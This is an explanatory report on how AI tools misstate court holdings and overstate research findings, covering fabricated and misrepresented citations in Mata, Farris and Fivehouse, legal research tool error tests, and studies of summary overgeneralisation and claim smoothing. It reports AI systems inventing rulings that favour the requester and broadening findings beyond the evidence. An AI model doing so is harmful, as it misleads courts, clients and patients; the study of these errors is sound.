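*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that AI systems can use the legal method at all. It describes a *ratio decidendi* as "an abstract legal concept, not an explicit piece of text". A system that recognises patterns in text may find every relevant passage and still fail to work out which principle decided the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the ratio as something readers construct from a judgment. Judges very rarely state it, and even when they do, their exact wording does not bind later courts.

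In an imaginary card game from Leval's lecture, one player holds three Jacks, the other holds a pair of Queens, and a court has to decide who wins. The court rules for the Jacks, explaining that Queens would win if both players had the same number of cards, but that three of a kind always beats a pair. It states both rules in the same confident tone, but the first is a dictum because the players did not hold equal numbers. A reader can't tell this from the rule's wording and has to know what the dispute was about.

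The objection rules out any tool that tries to find the holding by highlighting a sentence, but it does not show that readers or AI systems cannot describe a holding accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the law a statute creates is not identical to the statute's text either. Lawyers have to work out that law by interpretation, although their conventions for interpreting statutes are more settled than those for interpreting cases. The first two of the seven questions require the reader to identify the dispute before classifying any sentence, a step missing from Leval's card example.

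Readers also agree more often than the theoretical arguments suggest. *A Formal Model of Ratio Decidendi* acknowledges that scholars dispute whether a ratio exists at all, but notes that a working system of precedent assumes some consensus is possible about what a case decided. Abramowicz and Stearns found no shared theory of the distinction between holding and dictum, but they observe that judges' and scholars' intuitions often lead them to the same answer. The five different tests applied to Ms Dunn's case all gave the same result, that the remark about text messages was a dictum. A summary can avoid presenting that remark as a holding without settling the harder disputes.

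Readers of a well-reported trial have less to work out for themselves, because the researchers state their question and planned outcomes in advance. A history book or policy essay again leaves them more to work out, because its author may never say exactly what she set out to establish. Linna and Linna explain why the task is hard for AI, but they did not test how well any system performs it.

### Labelling asides instead of deleting them

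A summary that left out every aside would avoid status errors about them, but it could introduce breadth errors. Michael Boudin, a federal appeals judge, pointed out to Leval that a dictum can narrow a holding. Suppose a court rules that facts A, B and C entitle someone to win, and adds that she would have lost if D had also been true. D was not true, so the addition is a dictum, but without it the ruling looks broader than the judges intended. In Ms Dunn's case, the judge might have said that she would have lost if she had told Larkfield to keep using the closed address. A summary without that remark could make the ruling seem to cover people who had given such an instruction.

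Leaving out a passing remark can also mean taking a side in a dispute. A summary of *Payne v. Tennessee* that left out the sentence about fundamentally unfair trials as a dictum would have lost the principle Brenda Andrew later relied on. It would also have reflected the Tenth Circuit's view that the sentence was a dictum, which the Supreme Court rejected.

The answer is to keep such statements and label them. Leval thinks dicta can clarify a difficult subject and help people predict future rulings, and he objects only when judges fail to distinguish them from holdings. He agreed with Boudin about the warning concerning D but wanted the court to call it a dictum, because a later case might involve something slightly different from the D the judges had imagined. ICMJE similarly advises researchers that they may state new hypotheses when warranted but should "label them clearly".

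In ordinary prose, the verb can usually be the label. "Held" and "found" mark what a court or trial tested, while "suggested", "assumed" and "claimed" mark what a judge, researcher or manufacturer said without testing it. An unplanned comparison needs a few more words, such as "in an analysis they had not planned, the researchers found". Hopewell and colleagues report a review of 16,604 trials in which journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist published more complete reports on 25 of 27 items, but they say that a causal effect "cannot be proven". A summary that said CONSORT made reports more complete would omit that limit.

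A short summary cannot include every aside, and most can be left out without harm. It should keep those that limit the main conclusion, warn of a danger, or concern something the reader has asked about. For a patient with kidney disease, the sentence about excluded participants matters more than the exact fall in blood pressure. For a patient who wants to avoid a heart attack, the summary should mention the closing remark, if only to explain that the trial did not test it.

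The label should also be in the same sentence as the claim. The judge's remark about text messages became a "holding" partly because a later court left out the word "probably". A caveat in a separate sentence is even easier to lose, because the next person or AI system to shorten the summary can delete the whole sentence. "The researchers suggested, without measuring it, that the tablet might prevent heart attacks" is harder to shorten into a false claim than "The tablet might prevent heart attacks. The trial did not measure this."

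## How AI tools misstate real cases

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers who had used ChatGPT for research filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers produced what they said were copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He said that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

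*Mata* is famous for its invented cases, but the lawyers also misstated real ones. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI errors. Its entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Charlotin's written description of the brief covers only the invented material.

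### What the court records show

Charlotin generally includes a decision in his database only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on false material from an AI system. He sorts the errors into fabrications, false quotations and misrepresentations, and notes whether each concerned a case, another legal rule or an exhibit. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database listed 2,203 matters on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Hicks notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves.

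The total has risen quickly, partly because of late additions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 on 29 December 2025. The October list contained 939 matters from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions after that count, and the figure for 2026 will probably rise in the same way.

Totals also depend on what the compiler counts. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, took a figure of 239 cases from the same database because it was interested only in American lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a British tracker that reached 100 cases in October 2026 and includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

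Charlotin's count shows that courts keep finding these errors and that misrepresentation is common among them. It can't measure how often AI tools make them, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate, or how many were inaccurate but never checked.

Courts probably miss more misrepresentations than fabrications, because looking up a citation does not expose a misrepresentation. The 50 newest entries in a late May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database fit this explanation. Charlotin recorded a misrepresentation in 28 of them. In 26 of those 28, the court had also found something fabricated, and only one entry listed just a misrepresentation. Judges may read the real citations closely only after a fake one has made them suspicious, but AI drafts with one kind of error may also tend to contain the other.

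Some of the misrepresentations may have nothing to do with AI. In 39 of the same 50 entries, Charlotin lists the AI tool only as "implied", and the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* points out that lawyers have long distorted case law. Judges also do not always use Charlotin's labels. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Illinois case from late 2025 in which a brief for the Chicago Housing Authority misrepresented the law fourteen times, and the court called these errors blatant fabrications. It ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm $49,500.

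### Two briefs that cited real cases

Two American rulings from spring 2026 compare AI-drafted briefs with the real opinions in detail. The first is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). John Farris pleaded guilty, then appealed against a sentencing enhancement the trial judge had applied for his leadership role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload documents from the case to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI system, to create a first draft of the brief, and then spent six hours adding to it. The judges first became suspicious because the file he submitted was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

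In the brief, Howe told the court that it had reversed a similar enhancement in *United States v. Washington* (2013), holding that "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient". The court had actually upheld the enhancement, and the quotation does not appear in its opinion.

Howe correctly wrote that the court in *United States v. Anthony* (2002) vacated an enhancement, but he gave the wrong reason. He wrote that there was no evidence that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone, when the defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor. The court ruled only on how to do the counting that the enhancement required, which was irrelevant to Farris's appeal.

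The draft attached an invented reason to the real result in *Anthony*. This is not a status error, because the opinion doesn't give that reason even as an aside. It is not a breadth error either, because broadening the court's ruling about counting would not produce that reason. Someone who checked only whether the court had vacated the enhancement would have approved the citation, even though a case is useful as precedent because of its reason.

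Howe admitted that he had failed to verify the draft and that AI had produced the false quotations, including a third one that he had attributed to the sentencing guidelines. The judges wrote that citing real authorities "does not absolve him". They refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent their opinion to the court's chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

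The other ruling is the Eastern District of North Carolina's *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). Derence Fivehouse was challenging a change to the medication that the military's health programme covers. He asked to add material to the administrative record, the documents an agency had before it when it made a decision. Rudy Renfer, a federal government lawyer, opposed the request in a brief he had drafted with an AI tool. Fivehouse noticed that some of the quotations and holdings were wrong, and Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers checked them against the opinions.

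| Case cited | Renfer's account | What the opinion contains | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ohio Valley* (2009) | The court held that review "is limited to" the record before the agency | Review is "typically limited" to that record, but courts are often willing to look beyond it in certain environmental cases | Breadth error, arguably also a status error, and a misquotation |
| *Ohio Valley* again | The court rejected claims of an incomplete record because the plaintiffs had no evidence of specific omissions | No such ruling in its discussion of the record | Invented ruling |
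| *Ohio Valley* again | "Mere allegations" about what an agency "must have considered" are not enough | Neither phrase, and nothing on the point | Invented ruling and quotations |
| *Dow AgroSciences* (2011) | The court affirmed a refusal to admit evidence from outside the record | A ruling on whether courts could review a fisheries agency's opinion | Invented ruling |
| *Sierra Club* (2018), at 295–96 | Outside evidence is not allowed merely because plaintiffs think it would help | No such statement, and no page 296 | Invented ruling and page |

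In most of these errors, the AI tool attached a convenient ruling to a real case whose opinion contains nothing on the point, which makes them misrepresentations rather than exaggerations. The New York State Bar Association observes that AI inventions often favour the person who asked for them, and both briefs fit that description. Farris needed cases where a court had found that the defendant was not a leader, and the government needed cases where a court had refused to look beyond the record.

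The first citation to *Ohio Valley*, by contrast, distorts something the court did write. That case concerned the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. The court mentioned the usual limit on evidence in a clause beginning with "while", then explained why cases under that statute are different. Renfer's version dropped "typically", which made the rule broader. It also introduced the rule with "holding", although the court had used the rule as background to an exception.

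This is the closest either ruling comes to a dictum presented as a holding. Judge Numbers did not classify the sentence and said only that "at best, Renfer misquoted it". No court is known to have faulted AI-assisted text specifically for calling a dictum a holding. The error may not be rare, though, because a judge who has found invented quotations in a brief has little reason to ask whether the genuine ones were dicta, and Leval complained that judges themselves often present dicta as holdings.

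Judge Numbers also found that the legal arguments in Renfer's filings were valid, even though the citations did not support them. He still thought the misconduct was serious, partly because Renfer had at first blamed a clerical error and admitted using AI only under questioning. Renfer had lost his job by then, so the judge limited the sanction to a public reprimand. The judge was troubled that the errors could easily have gone unnoticed, since some judges lack the time to verify every citation and some clients can't afford to pay a lawyer to check the other side's cases.

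### Tests of research tools and summaries

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues measured the error rates of three commercial tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. They wrote or collected 202 legal queries and checked every answer. They registered the queries publicly before the test so that they could not later select the ones the tools got wrong. The set included 80 general research questions, 70 about particular places or recent changes in the law, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 that contained a false premise.

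Magesh and colleagues graded each answer on two points. An answer was *correct* if it was factually accurate and relevant to the query. A correct answer was *grounded* if it cited relevant legal documents that supported its key claims, *ungrounded* if it had no citation, and otherwise *misgrounded*. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. By that definition, Renfer's brief would have counted as a hallucination even though its legal arguments were valid.

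The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the queries. Westlaw's tool had the highest rate, and it also wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the queries accurately. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about half as often as Westlaw's tool, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the queries. To test the grading, a fourth person independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

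Several of the errors stated the opposite of what the court decided, and some of these probably began when the tool mistook the ruling under review for the court's own. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a California trial court had refused to enforce an agreement that banned a grocery store from a building, and the appeals court reversed. Westlaw's tool reported that the agreement "was found to be potentially inequitable and unenforceable", which was the trial court's view. It made the same kind of mistake about *Chizmar v. Mackie*, attributing a trial court's ruling to the Supreme Court of Alaska, which had reversed it. Opinions on appeal usually set out the decision under review before saying what is wrong with it, so a tool that takes a sentence from that part can state the opposite of the holding in nearly the court's own words.

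The tools also confused what a court described with what it decided. Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land, but the opinion describes that law only because the court went on to strike it down. Westlaw's tool reported that a federal appeals court had recognised a statute as unconstitutional, but the defendant had made that argument and the court had rejected it.

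A real and valid case can also lead a reader to law that no longer applies. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the legal test for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, but the tool had relied on its description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the source of the standard, and the US Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. Looking up *Reynolds* in a citator might not have revealed the problem, because the outdated law came from *Casey*.

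Finding the right document did not guarantee a correct answer. The researchers judged that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the hallucinations from Westlaw's tool and poor search results to 20%. For Lexis+ AI, poor search results contributed to 47% and reasoning errors to 28%. A hallucination could have more than one cause. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool.

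These rates describe three products in spring 2024. The companies have since changed the products, and Magesh and colleagues noticed the answers changing even during the study. They also deliberately chose difficult questions, so the rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use.

Summarizing a single opinion should be easier, because the model does not have to find the case first. *CASESUMM* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human summaries of US Supreme Court opinions. Law students read opinions from 33 cases, each with five summaries whose authors they did not know. The three human summaries were the Court's official syllabus, one from Westlaw and one from the free website Oyez. The other two came from GPT-4 Turbo and from Mistral 7B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on past syllabuses.

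The students most often preferred GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, especially for clarity, and reported about as few factual errors in them as in the official syllabuses. They found at least one error in roughly 20% of Mistral's summaries. Software that scored the summaries by their resemblance to the syllabus ranked Mistral above GPT-4 Turbo, so a summary can evidently resemble the syllabus closely and still get facts wrong.

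GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes were harder to notice. One of its summaries indicated that the Supreme Court had rejected a lower court's reasoning, when the Court had reversed the judgment because of a separate constitutional issue that took priority. Like Howe's account of *Anthony*, the summary gave the correct result but the wrong reason for it.

The comparison is encouraging about factual accuracy but provides little evidence about whether the models identify holdings correctly. Heddaya and colleagues asked the students to count false statements, and a student could miss the error if a summary put "the Court held" before an accurate paraphrase of a dictum. The researchers had also removed the concurrences and dissents, so the models could not confuse them with the majority opinion. The students completed only 57 readings in all.

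### Whether newer models do better

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether one of these problems, invented citations, fades as models improve. They gave 92 drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from an early GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found AI errors, and the models produced more than 8,000 case citations.

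The researchers looked up every citation in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the volume and page numbers belonged to different cases. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

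A low error rate does not necessarily mean less checking, because newer models put more citations in each document and the cases they cite are more obscure. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited was a landmark that other decisions had cited more than 500 times, while for one version of GPT-4o the median was 105 times. A lawyer is more likely to notice a mistake about a famous case than about one she has never read.

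Liu and colleagues did not measure misrepresentation in this experiment. They would have counted a citation to *Anthony* as sound if a model had given the right name and page but Howe's invented reason. (They studied misrepresentation separately, in a test of whether AI can detect bad citations.) Their figures are therefore a minimum for all citation errors, and can't show whether newer models describe real cases more faithfully than older ones. They also tested models rather than legal research products, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.1.

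Evidence about current legal products comes mostly from individual mistakes. Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal in August 2025, more than a year after Magesh and colleagues ran their tests, and Howe's law office acquired CoCounsel that month. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court in New York reviewed filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia* whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases show that lawyers still file errors from specialised tools, but not whether the tools make fewer errors than they did in 2024. Demir notes that developers' training and scoring methods tend to reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, which is one reason to expect some errors to persist.

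### Court rules on checking citations

American lawyers already have a duty to check what they file. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit said that this duty covers both the citations and the propositions they support, whatever tools a lawyer uses. Several states have begun to spell it out:

- **Florida** has amended its court rules. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), filings must now verify that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited".
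- **Texas** has a proposal under which anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The state's Supreme Court gave it preliminary approval on 26 June 2026.
- **California** has had a rule since September 2025 that requires courts to adopt policies on their own use of generative AI, including how to deal with false output. The State Bar has separately proposed that lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Public comment on the proposal closed on 6 August 2026, and Demir listed it in October as not yet adopted.

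Judges make these mistakes too, and California's rule for courts addresses that problem. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as apparent users of AI in *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026). A California appeals court reversed the judgment.

The wording of the rules for lawyers affects which errors the rules cover. All of them would cover the invented cases in *Mata*. Florida's phrase "accurately cited" clearly covers a wrong page number, such as page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295, but a lawyer could argue that it does not cover a wrong description of what the court decided. The Texas proposal mentions holdings. A judge could reasonably call Howe's reason for the decision in *Anthony* a fabricated holding. It would be harder to apply that label to Renfer's omission of "typically" from *Ohio Valley*, or to a real dictum introduced with "the court held". For those errors, courts would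 still have to rely on the general duty to check propositions. After Renfer's hearing was ordered, the head of his office put that duty more plainly, telling staff to check each quotation or proposition "with your eyes" in the actual source.

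## How AI summaries of research claim more than the research shows

Rudy Renfer's brief broadened a legal rule partly by leaving out the word "typically". AI summaries of research often overstate findings through equally small changes. The table shows four such changes, using the invented trial of a blood pressure tablet.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A qualifier disappears | "The tablet may also prevent heart attacks." | "The tablet also prevents heart attacks." |
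| The past tense becomes the present | "The tablet lowered systolic pressure." | "The tablet lowers systolic pressure." |
| A statement about the sample becomes general | "In 412 patients aged 50 to 70, the tablet lowered systolic pressure." | "In older people, the tablet lowered systolic pressure." |
| A description becomes advice | "The tablet lowered systolic pressure." | "Doctors should offer the tablet to patients with raised blood pressure." |

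The first change is a status error, because it turns a guess into a finding. The second and third are breadth errors. Changing "lowered" to "lowers" turns a result about the people in the trial into a claim about what the tablet does in general. A few such changes can make a claim far broader than the facts behind it, as the neighbour principle is far broader than the facts of Mrs Donoghue's case. The fourth change turns a description into advice, which needs more support. Whether doctors should offer the tablet also depends on its side effects and on what else they could prescribe, and the trial measured neither.

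### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, counted changes of the last three kinds in 4,900 summaries by ten models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. The models summarised 200 abstracts (the short summaries that open scientific papers) from leading journals such as *Nature* and the *Lancet*, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

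Two researchers read the conclusions in every original and every summary. They marked a text as "generalized" if it contained a finding in the present tense, a recommendation, or a generic. A generic is a present-tense statement about a whole category without a qualifier like "many" or "75%", such as "parental warmth is protective". A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and largely agreed with the first two.

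To measure overgeneralisation, Peters and Chin-Yee subtracted the number of originals with a generalised conclusion from the number of summaries with one. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised them in response to a simple request, 89 of its summaries contained one, so its overgeneralisation rate was 69%. Across three prompts, the rates for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 ranged from 26% to 73%. The rates for Claude models ranged from −1% to 20%, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts in this respect.

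The examples in the study vary in how much they matter. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of one kind than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, a change many readers would accept. Another abstract stated that its results supported using the Mediterranean diet to prevent further heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned this into advice that doctors "should" consider it as a preferred diet for their patients.

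In a more serious example, the original study reported that either of two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Peters and Chin-Yee report that LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

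The method counts grammatical forms and does not test whether a broader claim was justified. Scientists use the same forms freely. Outside medicine, 88 of the 100 original abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion, so the models had little room to generalise further.

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts write for other experts. The experts' summaries and the articles did not differ significantly in how often they generalised. The odds that a model's summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's summary. An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. If the experts had generalised in 20% of their summaries, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean the models generalised in about 55% of theirs, which is less than three times as often.

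The study's own abstract nevertheless says "nearly five times more likely". Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* went further and reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". The comparison with experts used only 600 of those summaries, none of them from a Llama model. Journalists evidently make overly broad claims too, and *Journal Watch* may be an unusually careful human standard.

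When the prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times as high as when it simply asked for a summary. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, the rate of generalised conclusions fell from 11% to 4%. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to people thinking of a pink elephant more when they try not to, but they have not tested this explanation.

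Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing the ten models in March 2025, and developers have since released several new generations, so the rates do not describe current systems. The finding that newer models mostly did worse than older ones does not describe current systems either. It compares the six models they tested in March 2025 with four that were already widely used in January 2024.

More recent studies suggest that the problem remains but depends on the task. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that most of the models it tested tended to make a text sound more certain when they rewrote it. In one example, Qwen3 8B, a small open model, turned a tentative reading of a medical scan into a definite one. When models rewrote texts repeatedly, most of the change in scientific texts came in the first rewrite, while in medical texts the changes built up from one version to the next, much as the remark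 about text messages in Ms Dunn's case became a "holding" through a chain of citations.

*SciZoom* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from two specialists who compared 223 model-written statements of research papers' contributions with the papers themselves. They judged 91.7% fully supported, 8.3% partially supported and none unsupported. Any overstatements would probably be among the partially supported statements. A model also has less occasion to generalise when listing a paper's contributions than when explaining what the paper's results mean for patients.

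### How people and models read general statements

Whether a generic misleads depends on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) took 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine and wrote each as a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees to rate, on five-point scales, how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each produced 50 sets of ratings for the same conclusions.

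Scientists read the generics more narrowly than laypeople did, and the models rated them as broader. Compared with laypeople's ratings of how widely a conclusion applied, psychologists' were 0.32 points lower, biomedical researchers' were 0.48 lower, ChatGPT-5's were 0.25 higher and DeepSeek's were 0.53 higher. The models also rated generics as much more credible than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 1.05 points and DeepSeek by 0.69. A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk" may therefore mean something narrower than her readers suppose, and a model may treat the sentence as broader than those readers do.

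These ratings suggest that models use generics so often partly because they have learned to associate this form with strong evidence. But only two models were tested, and they rated isolated sentences, so the ratings do not show what either would write in a summary.

In the study, laypeople rated past-tense conclusions as only somewhat less general than generics, so changing "lowers" back to "lowered" may do little to narrow how they read the claim. A summary can state the limits outright by giving the patients' ages and the length of the trial.

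### SmoothScore

The studies so far mostly gave a model one text at a time. AI research agents do something harder: they search the web, draw on many documents and write a long report with citations. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, developed a measure called SmoothScore for the way such reports overstate their sources. They call a claim "smoothed" if it meets three conditions:

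1. It is a conclusion drawn from a body of evidence.
2. Some of the evidence supports at least part of it.
3. As a whole, it is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

The second condition separates smoothing from invention. It also explains why an ordinary citation check can miss a smoothed claim. A reader who opens the cited source may find a passage that supports the claim, even though other passages, perhaps in the same source, limit it.

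The method has five steps. AI models carry out all of them, working from the full text of the documents that the report cites.

1. **Extract the claims.** A model copies out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keeps any hedges and conditions attached to them.
2. **Gather evidence.** For each claim, one agent looks through every document for passages that support it. A second, the "skeptic", looks for passages that contradict, qualify or limit it.
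3. **Find the aspects.** A model lists the different aspects of the claim that the documents discuss, such as cost or performance, and merges duplicates.
4. **Sort the evidence.** The model files each passage under the aspect it concerns, whichever side it favours, so that comparable findings are next to each other.
5. **Score the claim.** Another model, GPT-5, acts as judge. It compares the claim with the sorted evidence and gives it a score from 1 to 5.

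The score depends on how much a claim would have to change to be faithful. A claim scores 1 if it can stand as written, and 2 if it needs a caveat but keeps the same message. It scores 3 if it points in the right direction but its scope or certainty has to change, and 4 if it has to be made much narrower or reworded to show that the evidence is mixed. It scores 5 if it has to be replaced with a different conclusion.

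One report predicted that rewarding AI models for answers that software can check would become "a mainstream component" of training them to reason. The supporting agent found 61 relevant passages and the skeptic found 77, including one about a strong reasoning model trained in a different way. The prediction still scored only 2, because the report did not claim that the method would work everywhere or replace all others. The judge's instructions are to weigh passages by relevance instead of counting them.

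A report by Gemini Deep Research on fake satellite signals concluded that if a car combines satellite positioning with motion sensors and laser mapping, a fake signal "fundamentally cannot alter the physical reality of the road ahead". Its sources showed that this combination makes attacks harder and often detects them, but they also described ways it fails.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest result for each system across the datasets. A score of 3 or more means an important qualification is missing, and a score of 4 or more means a major distortion.

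| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| QUEST (open model) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

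At least 22% of claims scored 3 or more for every system on every dataset. The percentages cover only the reports' main conclusions, but busy readers are most likely to remember those. Gemini Deep Research produced major distortions at least ten times as often as Sol on every dataset.

The researchers identified three recurring patterns. "Scope expansion" means presenting a result from one setting as a general rule. "Premature closure" means using words such as "definitively proves" about an open question. "Unsupported composition" means combining several findings into a conclusion that none of the sources tested. For example, a report may claim that three ways of speeding up a model will work together, when each source tested only one. A legal brief can make the same mistake by combining rulings from different cases into a rule that no court has adopted.

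### How far to trust the judge

To validate the judge, GPT-5, two of the study's authors scored 73 claims using the same instructions, without knowing which system had written each one. Their scores were identical 58% of the time and within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5's scores matched the first author's almost as often, with 56% identical and 93% within one point.

Agreement is weaker at the threshold that matters most, a score of 3 or more. When GPT-5 scored a claim that high, the first author did so only 62% of the time. The percentages in the table could therefore be quite different with a human judge, and they would also change with another AI judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored the 73 claims more harshly than GPT-5 did. Sonnet 4.5 gave Gemini Deep Research's claims an average of 4.42, compared with 3.04 from GPT-5 and 2.71 from the first author.

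The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The validation claims came from three systems, and the first author and all three AI judges agreed that Luna smoothed least, followed by DR Tulu and then Gemini Deep Research. GPT-5 might favour writing like its own, and Luna and Sol also come from OpenAI, but the judges from Google and Anthropic ranked Luna best too. However, GPT-5 found a wider gap between Luna and Gemini Deep Research (1.33 points) than the first author did (0.75), and nobody checked Sol, QUEST or the two Claude models this way.

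### Why summaries overstate

A model that reads only part of a source can miss qualifications that appear elsewhere in it. On the largest dataset, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited. For the rest, it relied on excerpts from search results, typically about 585 characters long. Sonnet 5 opened 2%, but its search tool encrypts the text it returns, so the researchers could not tell how much of each page the model had already received.

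Singha Roy and colleagues tested this explanation by having Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 of the questions again. In some versions they turned off web search and supplied the full text of the documents each system had cited. In others they added instructions to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, and use conclusive language only where the sources justified it.

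| Conditions | Luna: claims scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: claims scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Full documents alone helped only modestly, but together with the instructions they more than halved the problem for both systems. Partial reading is therefore only part of the cause, since a model given the whole text may still leave out the limits unless someone asks for them. Similarly, QUEST visited 74% of the pages it cited on this dataset but still did worse than Luna, perhaps because a second model read the pages for it and passed on only extracts relevant to what QUEST was looking for.

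These instructions worked, while Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy backfired. One likely reason is that these instructions named the specific things to preserve, but the two studies also used different models and measures. The instructions also describe almost exactly what SmoothScore penalises, so some improvement was to be expected. With documents and instructions, the systems' reports were 30% to 40% longer than the originals, so the systems were not avoiding mistakes simply by writing less.

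**Relying on abstracts.** Many papers are behind paywalls, so a model may have only the abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, asked GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to rate how strongly each of about 14,000 articles stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion, where authors usually explain their doubts. The exceptions were the humanities and social sciences journals.

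Thelwall used a model as the reader because the question was how models interpret the text. But the study covers one model and one publisher, and Thelwall did not test whether summaries based on abstracts are worded more confidently than those based on full papers.

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, provide more direct evidence that the wording of an abstract affects what models write. They used 30 abstracts that described a cancer treatment favourably even though the trial had found no significant benefit on its main measure, a practice known as spin. Earlier researchers had written a neutral version of each. In one pair, both versions gave the same figures for the main result, but the version with spin concluded that the treatment was "at least as effective as" the alternative, while the neutral version concluded that it was "not more effective".

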